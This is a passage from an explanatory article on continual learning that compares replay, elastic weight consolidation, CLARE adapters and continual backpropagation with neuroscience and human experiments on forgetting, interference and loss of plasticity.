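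*CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot policies, used a version of replay in which half of the training data for each new task came from earlier tasks. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the replay buffer would hold one example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 1. Replaying it alongside task B is the same as the joint training already shown, in which performance on task A dips and the weights end at (0, 1).

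Retraining on old data requires storing it. Römer and colleagues add that old data may be unavailable for privacy reasons, and that choosing representative examples is hard. Each earlier task also gets a smaller share of the training data as tasks accumulate. If half of the data is old and split evenly between earlier tasks, then by the fortieth task each of the 39 earlier ones gets only about 1.3% of the total.

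Experience replay copies the part of the theory that prevents forgetting but not the part that makes learning fast, because the buffer, unlike the hippocampus, is not a learning system. A person can use a new fact minutes after hearing it because the hippocampus can support recall long before the neocortex has learned the fact. A policy with a replay buffer cannot use a stored example until slow training has changed its weights.

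Buffers also usually keep exact copies, whereas the hippocampus, on the 1995 account, keeps a compressed sketch. Generative replay is closer to the hippocampus in this respect, because it trains a network to produce imitation examples of old tasks. This saves storage, but the generating network must also avoid forgetting. Kudithipudi and colleagues see a possible parallel in recordings of sleeping animals, where some hippocampal activity looks random and doesn't match any waking experience.

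### Spines that stay

Another possibility is that synapses become harder to change once a skill depends on them. Neuroscientists call this synaptic consolidation. Most of the evidence comes from dendritic spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's branches where it receives signals from other neurons. Researchers can follow individual spines in a living mouse for months with a microscope.

In *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, Yang, Pan and Gan (2009) imaged mice learning to stay on a rotarod, a rod that spins faster and faster. Two days of training increased spine formation by about 5–7% in the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimbs. Running a similar distance on a slow rod didn't have this effect, so exercise alone can't explain it. Two more days of the same training produced no further increase, but training the mice to run in reverse did.

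Over 75% of the new spines disappeared within two weeks. Across mice, the share of spines that had formed in the first two days and were still there on day 7 correlated strongly with performance that day (0.93), while the total number of new spines barely correlated with it (−0.13).

The evidence for lifelong storage is weaker. Only 2 of 42 new spines that Yang and colleagues followed in the motor cortex lasted three months. From fitted curves, they estimated that the spines formed over two days and still present at the end of a mouse's life would number about two million, or about 0.04% of all its spines. They also found that mice trained for a week at one month old still had the skill at four months, even though about 30% of the spines present at one month had gone.

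*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, based partly on the study by Yang and colleagues. The paper cites that study as showing that learning enlarges spines, and that the enlarged spines persist through later learning and account for skill months afterwards. This overstates the findings. Yang and colleagues counted spines appearing and disappearing, but did not measure enlargement. Their strongest link between lasting spines and skill is a correlation at one week.

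A later experiment provides better evidence of cause. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues gave mice a light-sensitive form of a protein called Rac1, targeted at the spines that had grown during rotarod training. *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity* reports that blue light shrank those spines, and the mice lost the skill and soon fell off the rod. The researchers applied the light a day after training, according to *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines*. So a newly learned motor skill depends on particular spines, but the experiment doesn't show that brains keep old skills by making such spines resistant to new learning, which is the idea that EWC copies.

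### Deriving the EWC penalty

EWC begins with a question about probability: given the data from tasks A and B, which weights are most plausible? Write $\theta$ for all the weights, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the two sets of data. If the sets are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is the negative loss on task B, so training on B already maximises it. The last term doesn't depend on the weights. Everything the learner needs from task A is therefore in the middle term, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights was after training on A alone.

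Nobody can calculate that term exactly for a real network. Kirkpatrick and his co-authors approximate it with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$, the weights at the end of task A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so the middle term becomes a quadratic penalty for moving away from those weights:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

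$F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each weight behaves as if a spring were pulling it back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. The importance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to each weight. Near a minimum, it matches the curvature of the loss, so a weight is important if changing it makes the loss rise steeply.

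In the two-weight network, training on A ended at (0.5, 0.5). Both of A's inputs are 1, so both weights are equally important, with $F_1 = F_2 = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$, EWC minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 0.5)^2$$

where the first term is the loss on B. The second weight has no reason to move. The first settles halfway between the 0 that B requires and its old value of 0.5:

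| Method | Final weights | A's output (target 1) | B's output (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on B alone | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| EWC | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Replay | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Full-matrix penalty | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Adjusting $\lambda$ only shifts error between the two tasks, because A's shortfall and B's excess always add up to 0.5.

The trouble is that EWC treats each weight separately. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes in the two weights since task A. A's output depends on their sum, so its true loss is

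$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_2^2 + \delta_1\delta_2$$

EWC keeps the two squares but drops the product, the term that lets a fall in one weight make up for a rise in the other. A penalty that uses the full Fisher matrix keeps the product. In this example, that penalty equals A's loss exactly, so training follows the same path as replay and has the same dip.

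For a network with 15 million weights, however, the full matrix would have 225 trillion entries. EWC uses only the diagonal and stores three numbers per weight: its current value, old value and importance. This storage doesn't have to grow with the number of tasks, because the quadratic penalties for several tasks can be combined into a single one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. For each task, they applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every image. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier rearrangements. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the new task well and retained the old one. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, likewise found much less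 forgetting than with plain training, but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

The harder test used sets of ten Atari video games. Scores for each game ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without EWC, the agents' total stayed below 1 out of 10. With it, they learned several games but still scored lower than ten separate networks would have. The agents also had a separate short-term replay buffer and a few separate parameters for each game, so this didn't test EWC's penalty on a fully shared network.

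To find the problem, the researchers added noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise in directions that were completely unimportant according to the Fisher information should have had no effect, but it lowered the score about as much as noise that was merely smaller in the important weights. EWC had therefore underestimated the importance of some weights.

Synapses probably don't work much like EWC. EWC calculates importance when a task ends, so something has to detect that moment. The Atari agent inferred which game it was playing, and telling it the correct game helped only modestly. How easily a synapse changes depends on its own history, a property called metaplasticity. Fast and slow chemical processes let a brief signal leave a temporary trace, while repeated strong signals leave a permanent one. Synapses also appear and disappear, whereas EWC works on a fixed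 set of connections. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* describes the factors that determine how long spines last as only partly understood, so the comparison with EWC is still incomplete.

### Separate circuits and added parameters

A brain could also avoid interference by using different synapses for different skills, and the reverse-running result suggests that it does. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of dendritic spines in the living brain* concludes from similar work that different motor skills probably use different groups of synapses, since a new task still causes many spines to turn over in mice that have already learned another.

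Cichon and Gan found that different tasks triggered electrical spikes on different branches of the same neurons in the mouse motor cortex. *Emergence of Stable Synaptic Clusters on Dendrites Through Synaptic Rewiring* reports that they also found this separation was necessary to prevent training on one task from harming another. This is unusually direct evidence about interference, though only for motor tasks in mice.

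Neurogenesis, the growth of new neurons, is a more speculative example in adults. Adult mice produce more neurons in richer surroundings. This correlation fits the idea that new neurons make room for new memories, but does not establish it. Schmidgall, Achterberg and colleagues (2023) say in *Brain-inspired learning in artificial neural networks* that the role of neurogenesis in learning is not fully understood.

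The engineering counterpart is to add parameters for new tasks and leave the old ones alone. CLARE is a recent version for vision-language-action (VLA) models, robot policies that map images and a verbal instruction to movements. Its base model has about 200 million parameters, which stay frozen during continual learning. To learn a task, the system adds adapters, small side networks attached to some of the model's layers. An adapter squeezes a layer's input down to a few numbers, expands them again, and adds the result to the layer's normal output:

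$$M(x) = M_{\text{pre}}(x) + A^*(x)$$

$M_{\text{pre}}$ is the original layer and $A^*$ is the chosen adapter. Training updates only the new adapters, so learning a task can't overwrite the parameters of an earlier one.

The robot then needs to pick the right adapter without being told which task it faces. For every task, CLARE trains small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. When the robot acts, each autoencoder reconstructs the current input to its layer, and the one with the smallest error determines which adapter to use. This is close to Ratcliff's recognition test and may carry the same risk that everything comes to look familiar.

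The same errors determine whether a layer needs a new adapter. Before training on a task, the system measures how many standard deviations each existing autoencoder's error on the new data is above its usual level. If every autoencoder in a layer exceeds a threshold, the layer gets a new adapter. Otherwise it reuses the best-matching one. At least one layer always gets a new adapter, because Römer and colleagues found that every task needed some new parameters.

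The two-weight network also shows how CLARE works. The weights stay frozen at (0.5, 0.5) while an adapter, starting from (0, 0), is trained on B. The adapter ends at (−0.5, 0), which brings B's output to exactly 0. A's output stays at 1 as long as the router keeps the adapter off for A, but drops to 0.5 if the router switches it on. Preventing forgetting therefore depends on recognizing the task correctly.

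On a stream of 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, CLARE averaged a success rate of 83.6% across old and new tasks, with about zero forgetting (NBT), while replay averaged 66.1%. Replay did slightly better on tasks it had just learned, at 87.3% against CLARE's 82.9%, so CLARE's advantage came from retention.

Römer and colleagues also taught a real robot arm five tasks. At the end, it succeeded in nine out of ten attempts at putting a bowl on a plate and nine out of ten at closing a drawer, but only three out of ten at putting a moka pot on a stove. The moka pot score went from two to five to three over three rounds of tests while the adapters trained for that task stayed frozen, so small differences between scores are weak evidence. The team also set the expansion threshold to zero on the real robot, which in effect gives every layer a new adapter for each task. Those trials therefore provide little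 evidence about whether CLARE can share adapters between tasks.

Each task adds about 2% more parameters, so fifty tasks would roughly double the size of the model. In one simulated test, raising the threshold cut the number of adapters from 60 to 16 with only a slight loss in performance. But every task still needs its own autoencoders in every expandable layer. On the real robot, the autoencoders were larger than the adapters, so more of the added parameters went into recognizing tasks than into performing them.

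Freezing is also a cruder form of protection than anything in the mouse studies. Motor learning in mice both adds and removes synapses, and the circuit can still change afterwards. Once frozen, a CLARE adapter never changes, so later experience can't refine the skill it stores.

### Chemical signals that control learning

Synapses also change more readily at some times than at others. Small groups of neurons release neuromodulators, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, across large areas of the brain, and these chemicals affect both neural activity and learning. Kudithipudi and colleagues link dopamine to the difference between expected and actual reward, and noradrenaline to surprise.

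Schmidgall and colleagues describe learning rules based on this. In ordinary Hebbian learning, a connection gets stronger when the units at both ends are active together. A three-factor rule multiplies that change by a reward $R$:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, x_i x_j R$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activities of the two units. This version is unreliable, because a reward keeps pushing the weight even when it already has the ideal value. A better rule adds a small random disturbance $\Delta x_j$ to the receiving unit and uses the disturbance in place of the activity:

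$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, x_i \, \Delta x_j R$$

Disturbances that lead to high rewards influence future behaviour more than those that lead to low rewards, and on average the weights change in ways that increase reward.

Neither rule prevents forgetting by itself, since learning from a new task's rewards can still overwrite what was learned for an old one. To prevent forgetting, the signal has to control where or when learning happens. Some systems for robot memory tasks use a novelty signal to decide whether an experience fits an existing group of memories or needs a new one. CLARE's threshold has a similar function, although Römer and colleagues don't present it as neuromodulation. Such a signal takes almost no storage, but the method depends on detecting novelty correctly. It is also much simpler than neuromodulation in the brain, where several chemicals have different effects on different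 regions.

### Brains also forget

The mice in the rotarod study lost old spines as well as gaining new ones. One to two weeks of training increased the loss, and mice that lost more spines performed better, with a correlation of 0.94. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that learning involves pruning existing connections. The loss is evidence that the brain actively removes spines, but not necessarily that it forgets, because nobody tested whether a memory disappeared with them.

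In one experiment, switching on an engineered, light-sensitive form of Rac1 was enough to erase a skill. Neurons have their own Rac1, so brains contain at least some of the machinery for actively erasing memories. Because the trigger was artificial, the experiment can't show how often brains use it in ordinary life.

Some apparent forgetting is new learning. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that in one part of the mouse frontal cortex, learning to fear a sound eliminates dendritic spines, while learning that the sound has become harmless leads to new ones. This fits the earlier point that a fear can return after it seems to have gone.

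Keeping every memory can be a disadvantage. Pisupati and Niv suggest that some forms of anxiety may come from protecting outdated threat associations too well, and they mention a similar proposal about relapse in addiction. They describe a good learner as one that sorts its experience into contexts, protects what it learned in each, and creates a new context only when the evidence supports one. A learner with too many contexts would be unable to share knowledge between them, while in one with too few, new learning would interfere with old.

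Perfect retention is therefore the wrong standard for an artificial learner too. If task A never comes back in the two-weight network, plain training on B is the best of the methods in the table that store nothing from A. It gets B exactly right, while EWC leaves B's output at 0.25 to protect a skill that is no longer useful. A robot with frozen adapters would have a related problem if its owner replaced the stove. The old adapter would stay unchanged, so the robot would need a new adapter and a router that no longer selected the old one.

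## Humans and networks learning the same tasks in sequence

In 2018, psychologists at the University of Oxford gave people and neural networks the same two tasks and varied how often the task changed. People did best when they learned one task at a time, a schedule that makes networks forget the earlier task.

### Trees in two gardens

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, used computer-generated pictures of trees that varied across five levels of leafiness and five of branchiness. On each trial, a volunteer saw one of two gardens, then a tree, and decided whether to plant it. Leafiness determined how well trees grew in one garden, and branchiness did in the other. The volunteers had to work this out from the points they won or lost.

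In the first experiment, about 200 people each completed 200 training trials per garden. One group finished all 200 in one garden before moving to the other. The other groups switched every 20 trials, every two trials, or at random. The test then mixed 100 trials from each garden, with new trees and no feedback.

The group that had switched only once scored highest. It beat the randomly mixed group by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.43 on test trials where the garden had just changed. People who had trained on the random mix were more likely to apply a single compromise rule, combining leafiness and branchiness, in both gardens.

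Flesch and colleagues then trained convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, with 10,000 trials per task. Each picture included the garden, so the networks could in principle tell which task they faced. They mastered both tasks when the trials were randomly mixed. When each task was instead trained in one long block, they mastered the first task, but their performance on it fell to chance after they learned the second.

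The human experiments compared schedules, so they don't show that people who learned in blocks forgot nothing about the first garden. The team dropped anyone who scored 55% or less at test, and kept 583 of 768 people across all the experiments. This removes people who learned nothing, but it also selects participants on the same score that the study compares. The advantage of blocks disappeared when the rules depended on a mixture of leafiness and branchiness that is hard to put into words.

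Some of the difference between people and networks probably comes from experience, since adults have seen trees all their lives and the original networks started from random weights. In a second experiment, volunteers first arranged the trees on a screen by similarity. Those who already organized them by leafiness and branchiness gained more from learning in blocks. To give networks a similar head start, Flesch and colleagues trained one to compress tree pictures into two numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them. The two numbers came to represent leafiness and branchiness. A task network that received this compressed description forgot less, though it still forgot.

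That doesn't explain why mixing should hurt people's learning. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* offers one possible reason, using a network in which the signal for the current task fades gradually. The leftover signal often belongs to the wrong garden when tasks are randomly mixed, but nearly always belongs to the right one when they come in long blocks.

Later results make the advantage of blocked training look less general. In *The influence of blocked versus interleaved training regimes and sleep*, Habibi, Senoussi and colleagues (2025) taught people three ways of sorting insects. In their first experiment, with 89 people, the blocked group was well ahead late in training (80% against 67%) but not at test (75% against 73%). In a second experiment, which showed the insect before the task cue and used more meaningful labels, the blocked group stayed ahead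 at test and 24 hours later.

In education research, mixing examples of different concepts usually works better than blocking them. *Spelling acquisition in children through interleaved practice* cites meta-analyses that found a medium-sized average benefit from mixing. According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, people tend to learn better in blocks when a task follows succinct rules, as it did in the tree experiment, and better from a mixture when it doesn't.

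### Plants in summer and winter

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested forgetting more directly by returning to the first task. Volunteers used a dial to place six fictional plants on a ring representing locations on a planet. They gave each plant's summer location, saw the correct answer, then gave its winter location. The winter location was always the same angle away from the summer one, for example 120° clockwise.

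After 120 trials of this (task A), the volunteers had 120 trials with six new plants (task B). The angle stayed the same for one group, changed by 30° for another (Near), and changed by 180° for a third (Far). Everyone then went back to the first six plants, with feedback only for summer, so that their winter answers would show which rule they were using. The experiment took 35 minutes on average. The analysis covered 305 people, each paired with a small network that received the same trials in the same order, repeated 100 times per phase.

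Holton and colleagues measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy from the last round of task A to the first round of task B. In both people and networks, transfer was best when the rule stayed the same and worst when it changed by 180° (the Far condition). The measure partly guarantees this result. Accuracy falls from 1 for a perfect answer to 0 for the opposite side of the ring, so a learner that keeps using the old rule loses 30/180, or 0.17, when the rule changes by 30° (the Near condition) and 1 in the Far condition. The networks did almost exactly that. But their training curves show that they also learned differently in the two conditions. Their error began falling immediately in the Near condition but stayed flat at first in the Far condition.

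When the old plants came back, the Near networks applied the new rule to them, which meant they had completely lost the old one. The Far networks went back to the old rule without trouble. People in the Near group were also more likely than those in the Far group to use the new rule on old plants, but the difference was much smaller than in the networks (95% confidence interval 8 to 31 percentage points). This comparison leaves out 28 people who never learned the new rule.

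Volunteers who used the new rule may still have remembered the old one. Without winter feedback, they could reasonably have thought that the planet had changed and the new rule now applied. Timing how quickly they relearned the old rule would help to distinguish this from forgetting, but the experiment didn't include such a test.

### Why a change of 180° did no harm

A 180° change sounds like the largest possible conflict, but the network could treat the two tasks as unrelated. It has four outputs, two coordinates for the summer location and two for the winter one. Take the correct answers for an old plant and a new plant, and calculate their dot product. If $\phi$ is the angle from the old plant's summer location to the new plant's, and $\delta$ is the change in the rule, the result is

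$$\cos\phi + \cos(\phi + \delta)$$

When $\delta$ is 180°, the two terms cancel for every pair of plants. When it is 30°, they mostly reinforce each other.

After task A, the network represented all the plants on one two-dimensional plane in its hidden layer, and a single set of output weights mapped each point on the plane to a summer and a winter location. New plants with a similar rule fit on the same plane, so the network learned them quickly. But learning them also changed the output weights, which the network still relied on to locate the old plants.

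In the Far condition, a new plant's summer trials push its position on the plane one way and its winter trials push it back, so the network makes little progress until it develops new dimensions. Holton and colleagues found that the number of dimensions doubled in this condition, and that the planes for the two tasks were at 90° to each other, compared with 0° in the Near condition.

So a 180° change is a special case. A 90° change would leave some overlap, so we can't use the Far group's results, from either people or networks, to estimate how much dissimilar tasks generally interfere with each other.

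### Lumpers and splitters

The Near group's average combines two patterns of behavior. Of the 80 people in the analysis, 38 mostly applied the new rule to the old plants and 42 went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters, after Charles Darwin's terms for naturalists who merge species and those who divide them.

Lumpers adapted better to the new plants and did better on one plant in task A whose winter location they never saw and had to infer from the rule. Splitters were better at remembering individual summer locations, which they could not infer from a rule. Splitters also remembered more accurately whether they had first seen a plant in the first or second half of the experiment (90% against 76%). The lumpers' better results were therefore not just due to paying more attention.

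The researchers reproduced much of this pattern by changing the size of the networks' starting weights:

| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when task B began | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

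"Rich" networks start with very small weights into the hidden layer. The layer is almost inactive at first, so training has to build an internal representation, with only the dimensions the task needs. The representations of all the plants end up on nearly the same plane, with an angle of about 0.5° between the two tasks.

"Lazy" networks start with large weights, which give every plant its own strong, random pattern across the 50 hidden units. Training mostly changes how the output weights map those patterns to outputs. Random patterns across many units overlap little, which limits both interference and transfer. The angle between tasks was about 75°, and the networks applied the new rule to old plants with probability 0.20, compared with 1.0 for rich networks.

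The networks resemble people only in behaviour. Holton and colleagues had no brain recordings, and they acknowledge that the size of a network's starting weights has no direct counterpart in biology. They also don't know whether a person who is a lumper in this task would be one in another.

Lazy networks matched the splitters better than EWC, replay or networks with separate modules did, because splitters avoided interference without generalizing well. The mechanisms that EWC and replay imitate may need longer than 35 minutes.

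### Which kinds of similarity cause harm

Two tasks can be similar in their inputs or in the outputs they require. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (Hiratani, 2024) separates these two kinds of similarity with a teacher-student model, in which a fixed "teacher" generates the correct answers and a "student" network learns to reproduce them.

Each example has a few hidden factors $s$, such as the size and ripeness of a fruit. One matrix, $A$, turns the factors into the input that the student receives, and another, $B$, turns them into the correct answer:

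$$x = As, \qquad y = Bs$$

The student has a single layer of weights. Hiratani calls the correlation between the two tasks' $A$ matrices feature similarity, $\rho_a$, and the correlation between their $B$ matrices readout similarity, $\rho_b$. If the input has many more dimensions than there are hidden factors, then on average

$$\text{transfer} = \rho_a(2\rho_b - \rho_a)$$

$$\text{retention} = 1 - \rho_a^2(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$$

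Here 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than an untrained network, and a negative score is worse than that. Putting in some values gives:

| Feature similarity | Readout similarity | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Requiring new outputs for familiar inputs is harmful. The network responds with a full-strength answer unrelated to the correct one, which is a larger error than giving no answer. Unfamiliar inputs that require familiar outputs do almost no damage.

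According to *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021), several studies had found that forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. This had seemed odd, but Hiratani's model helps explain it. In the model, this pattern appears when the required outputs stay the same, and even then retention falls only to 0.94. If the outputs are unrelated, retention keeps falling as the inputs become more alike.

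The tree task is close to the worst case for interference, because the same trees need different answers depending only on the garden. In the plant task, every plant had its own input unit, so the old and new inputs had nothing in common, and a single-layer network would have shown neither transfer nor interference. The interference arose because the hidden layer placed the new plants on the same plane as the old ones. Comparing tasks by their surface features could therefore miss the overlap that causes interference.

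Hiratani also tested a network with a hidden layer on handwritten digits. Rearranging the pixels between tasks reduced retention only slightly, while changing the required outputs made both transfer and retention negative. Many continual-learning tests, including the first test of EWC, rearrange pixels, so they may overstate how well methods would work on a robot that has to do something new with familiar objects.

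In the linear model, a penalty based on the full Fisher matrix preserved performance on the old task almost perfectly without reducing transfer, unless the two tasks had nearly identical inputs. EWC's weight-by-weight version of this penalty was less reliable, but it did much better on the digits than the theory predicted, possibly because few hidden units were active at a time. The two-weight network probably makes EWC look worse than it is, because both inputs are always active for task A.

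### Similar tasks side by side

Similarity between tasks can also slow learning before there is anything to forget. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) had 54 people learn two tasks in a random mixture while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity. In each task, people predicted whether a seed would grow, based on the amounts of water and light for one seed and on horizontal and vertical position for the other. The underlying pattern was the same in both tasks for half the participants and flipped in the second task for the other half.

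The shared pattern lowered accuracy during training, although the researchers had expected it to help. People with the same pattern in both tasks got 60.4% of answers right, compared with 66.6% for the others. Guessing would give 50%. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a later test, but with 27 people per group, that is weak evidence that it had closed.

In the shared-pattern group, brain activity for corresponding stimuli in the two tasks was similar during training. By the test it had become dissimilar, as in the other group. This fits the idea that people gradually learned to keep the tasks apart, but the recordings can't show that the separation caused the improvement.

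Menghi and colleagues reproduced the slower learning in a network whose inputs for the two tasks partly overlapped. The shared pattern made no difference when the inputs were completely separate and helped a great deal when they were identical, because the network could then treat both tasks as one.

Holton and colleagues found that a similar rule made the second task easier. Menghi and colleagues suggest that the schedule may explain the difference, since the plant experiment taught one task at a time. *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, a follow-up by Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues, compared mixing the tasks with learning them in blocks. Mixing again hurt performance when the tasks shared a structure, while learning in blocks improved performance and transfer. But blocks helped only when people learned the water-and-light task before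 the position task. Until someone explains why the order matters, this is weak evidence for a general rule about teaching similar tasks one at a time.

### Do people avoid interference?

People often suffer less interference than a simple network trained from scratch, but the common claim that they avoid it is too strong. Nearly half of the Near group applied the new rule to the old plants, and the splitters who didn't were worse at generalizing. How much interference people suffer depends on the tasks, the schedule and the person.

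People's advantage in learning speed was clearer. They learned the plant rules in 120 trials per task, while the networks had 12,000. On the tree tasks, people had 200 trials per task and the networks had 10,000. Prior experience accounts for an unknown part of this advantage, since adults already understand seasons, angles and the idea of a rule.

These experiments are weak evidence about skills that people keep for decades. The volunteers in the plant experiment returned to the first task within the hour, without sleeping in between and with no reason to care about the rule afterwards. Habibi and colleagues waited longer, but only a day, and found no benefit from sleep, as accuracy held steady in one experiment and fell in the other. Nobody checked whether learning about plants interfered with an older skill, such as reading a clock. It almost certainly didn't, and people usually mean this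 kind of protection when they say that humans don't forget catastrophically.

The networks were also unrepresentative of current AI systems. In the main plant experiment, they were linear, with 50 hidden units and no earlier training, although Holton and colleagues found the same main effects in small nonlinear networks. A large pretrained model would be a fairer comparison for an adult with years of prior experience.

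## Networks that gradually lose the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time on changing data can get worse at learning. It learns each new task less well than it learned the early ones, and eventually less well than a newly initialized network would. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Forgetting matters only if someone still needs the old skill, but loss of plasticity can be a problem even if the old tasks never come back. It may take hundreds of tasks to become obvious, whereas the stability gap appears just after a task switch.

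In a table of scores with one row per training stage and one column per task, forgetting appears as a drop down a column. If the tasks are equally hard, loss of plasticity appears as a drop along the diagonal, which holds each task's score right after training on it. Backward transfer (BWT) doesn't measure this decline, and may even improve as the network learns less.

Psychologists reported this loss of learning ability in small networks around 2000. The best-known evidence for deep networks comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments were much longer than usual.

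### Pictures, classes and a slippery floor

Their first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 1,000 classes with 700 images each and made a sequence of tasks with two classes per task, such as cats and houses. For each task, they trained a convolutional network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and tested it on 200 others. They kept the network's weights from one task to the next, except for those leading into the two output units, which they reset to zero.

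On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it had become much worse at learning, whatever the learning rate. With some learning rates it did worse than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with others it did only slightly better, so its hidden layers had become almost no help.

The second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. An 18-layer network started with five classes and received five more at a time, with 200 passes through the data at each stage. It kept training on all the old classes, so missing data can't explain a decline. Because adding classes also makes the task harder, Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with a new one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier learning helped at first. After 40 classes the older network began to fall behind, and with all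 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's.

In the third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints learned to walk forwards quickly without wasting effort. Every 2 million time steps, the researchers changed the friction between its feet and the floor, drawing a new value between 0.02 and 2.00. The ant learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. It did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. The optimizer's default settings partly caused this decline by allowing very large weight changes. Better settings helped a lot, but performance still declined substantially after the first two changes.

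The ant also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Experiments of this kind typically stop at about 3 million steps, so researchers would usually miss the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both problems, saying that the ant forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn one.

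### What changes inside the network

The learning algorithm is the same on the first task and the thousandth. Only the weights differ, so the small random initial weights must have some property that training destroys. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany the decline in learning.

Each unit in these networks outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is also zero, so those weights stop changing and the unit is called dead. In a stream of 800 handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels rearranged in a different way, up to 25% of the units died.

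The weights also grow. Large weights can make the error surface far steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent.

Finally, the representations become less varied, as units come to duplicate one another. The researchers measured this with the effective rank of a layer. They broke the layer's activity down into independent patterns and calculated each pattern's share $p_k$ of the total strength:

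$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

Two equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 2. If one has 99% of the strength and the other 1%, the effective rank is about 1.06, so the second pattern adds very little.

A network with one input $x$ and two hidden units is enough to show why dead and duplicate units are hard to repair. Let $w_i$ be the weight into unit $i$, $v_i$ the weight out of it, and $f$ the function that turns its input into its activation. One step of gradient descent changes the incoming weight by

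$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(y - t)\,v_i\,f'(w_i x)\,x$$

For a dead unit, the slope $f'$ is zero, so its incoming weights don't change. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates, so gradient descent never separates them and the network can only use them as one unit.

Joudaki et al. (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, analyse both traps mathematically for larger networks. They also find that compressing a representation into few dimensions helps a network generalize on a fixed task but pushes the network towards the traps.

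These changes probably don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that randomly silences units during training, made the loss worse in the digit experiment, yet dead units, weight size and effective rank all looked much as they did under ordinary training. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues examine the curvature of the error surface when a new task begins. They found that useful curved directions vanish before the network fails, leaving gradient descent few useful directions to follow. Dead units could contribute to this, since small changes to the weights into a dead unit don't affect the error.

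### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the gradient in a network with several layers. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, adds a small amount of random replacement to it. At every update, the algorithm does the following:

1. It changes all the weights by gradient descent as usual.
2. It updates a running score of how useful each hidden unit is.
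3. It finds the units old enough to replace, meaning those that have gone more than a set number of updates since their last reset.
4. It multiplies the number of these units in each layer by a tiny replacement rate and adds the result to a counter. When the counter passes 1, the least useful of these units in that layer is reset, and the counter goes down by 1.
5. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero.

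The usefulness score $u_i$ combines a unit's activation $h_i$ with the weights $w_{ik}$ that lead from it to units $k$ in the next layer:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

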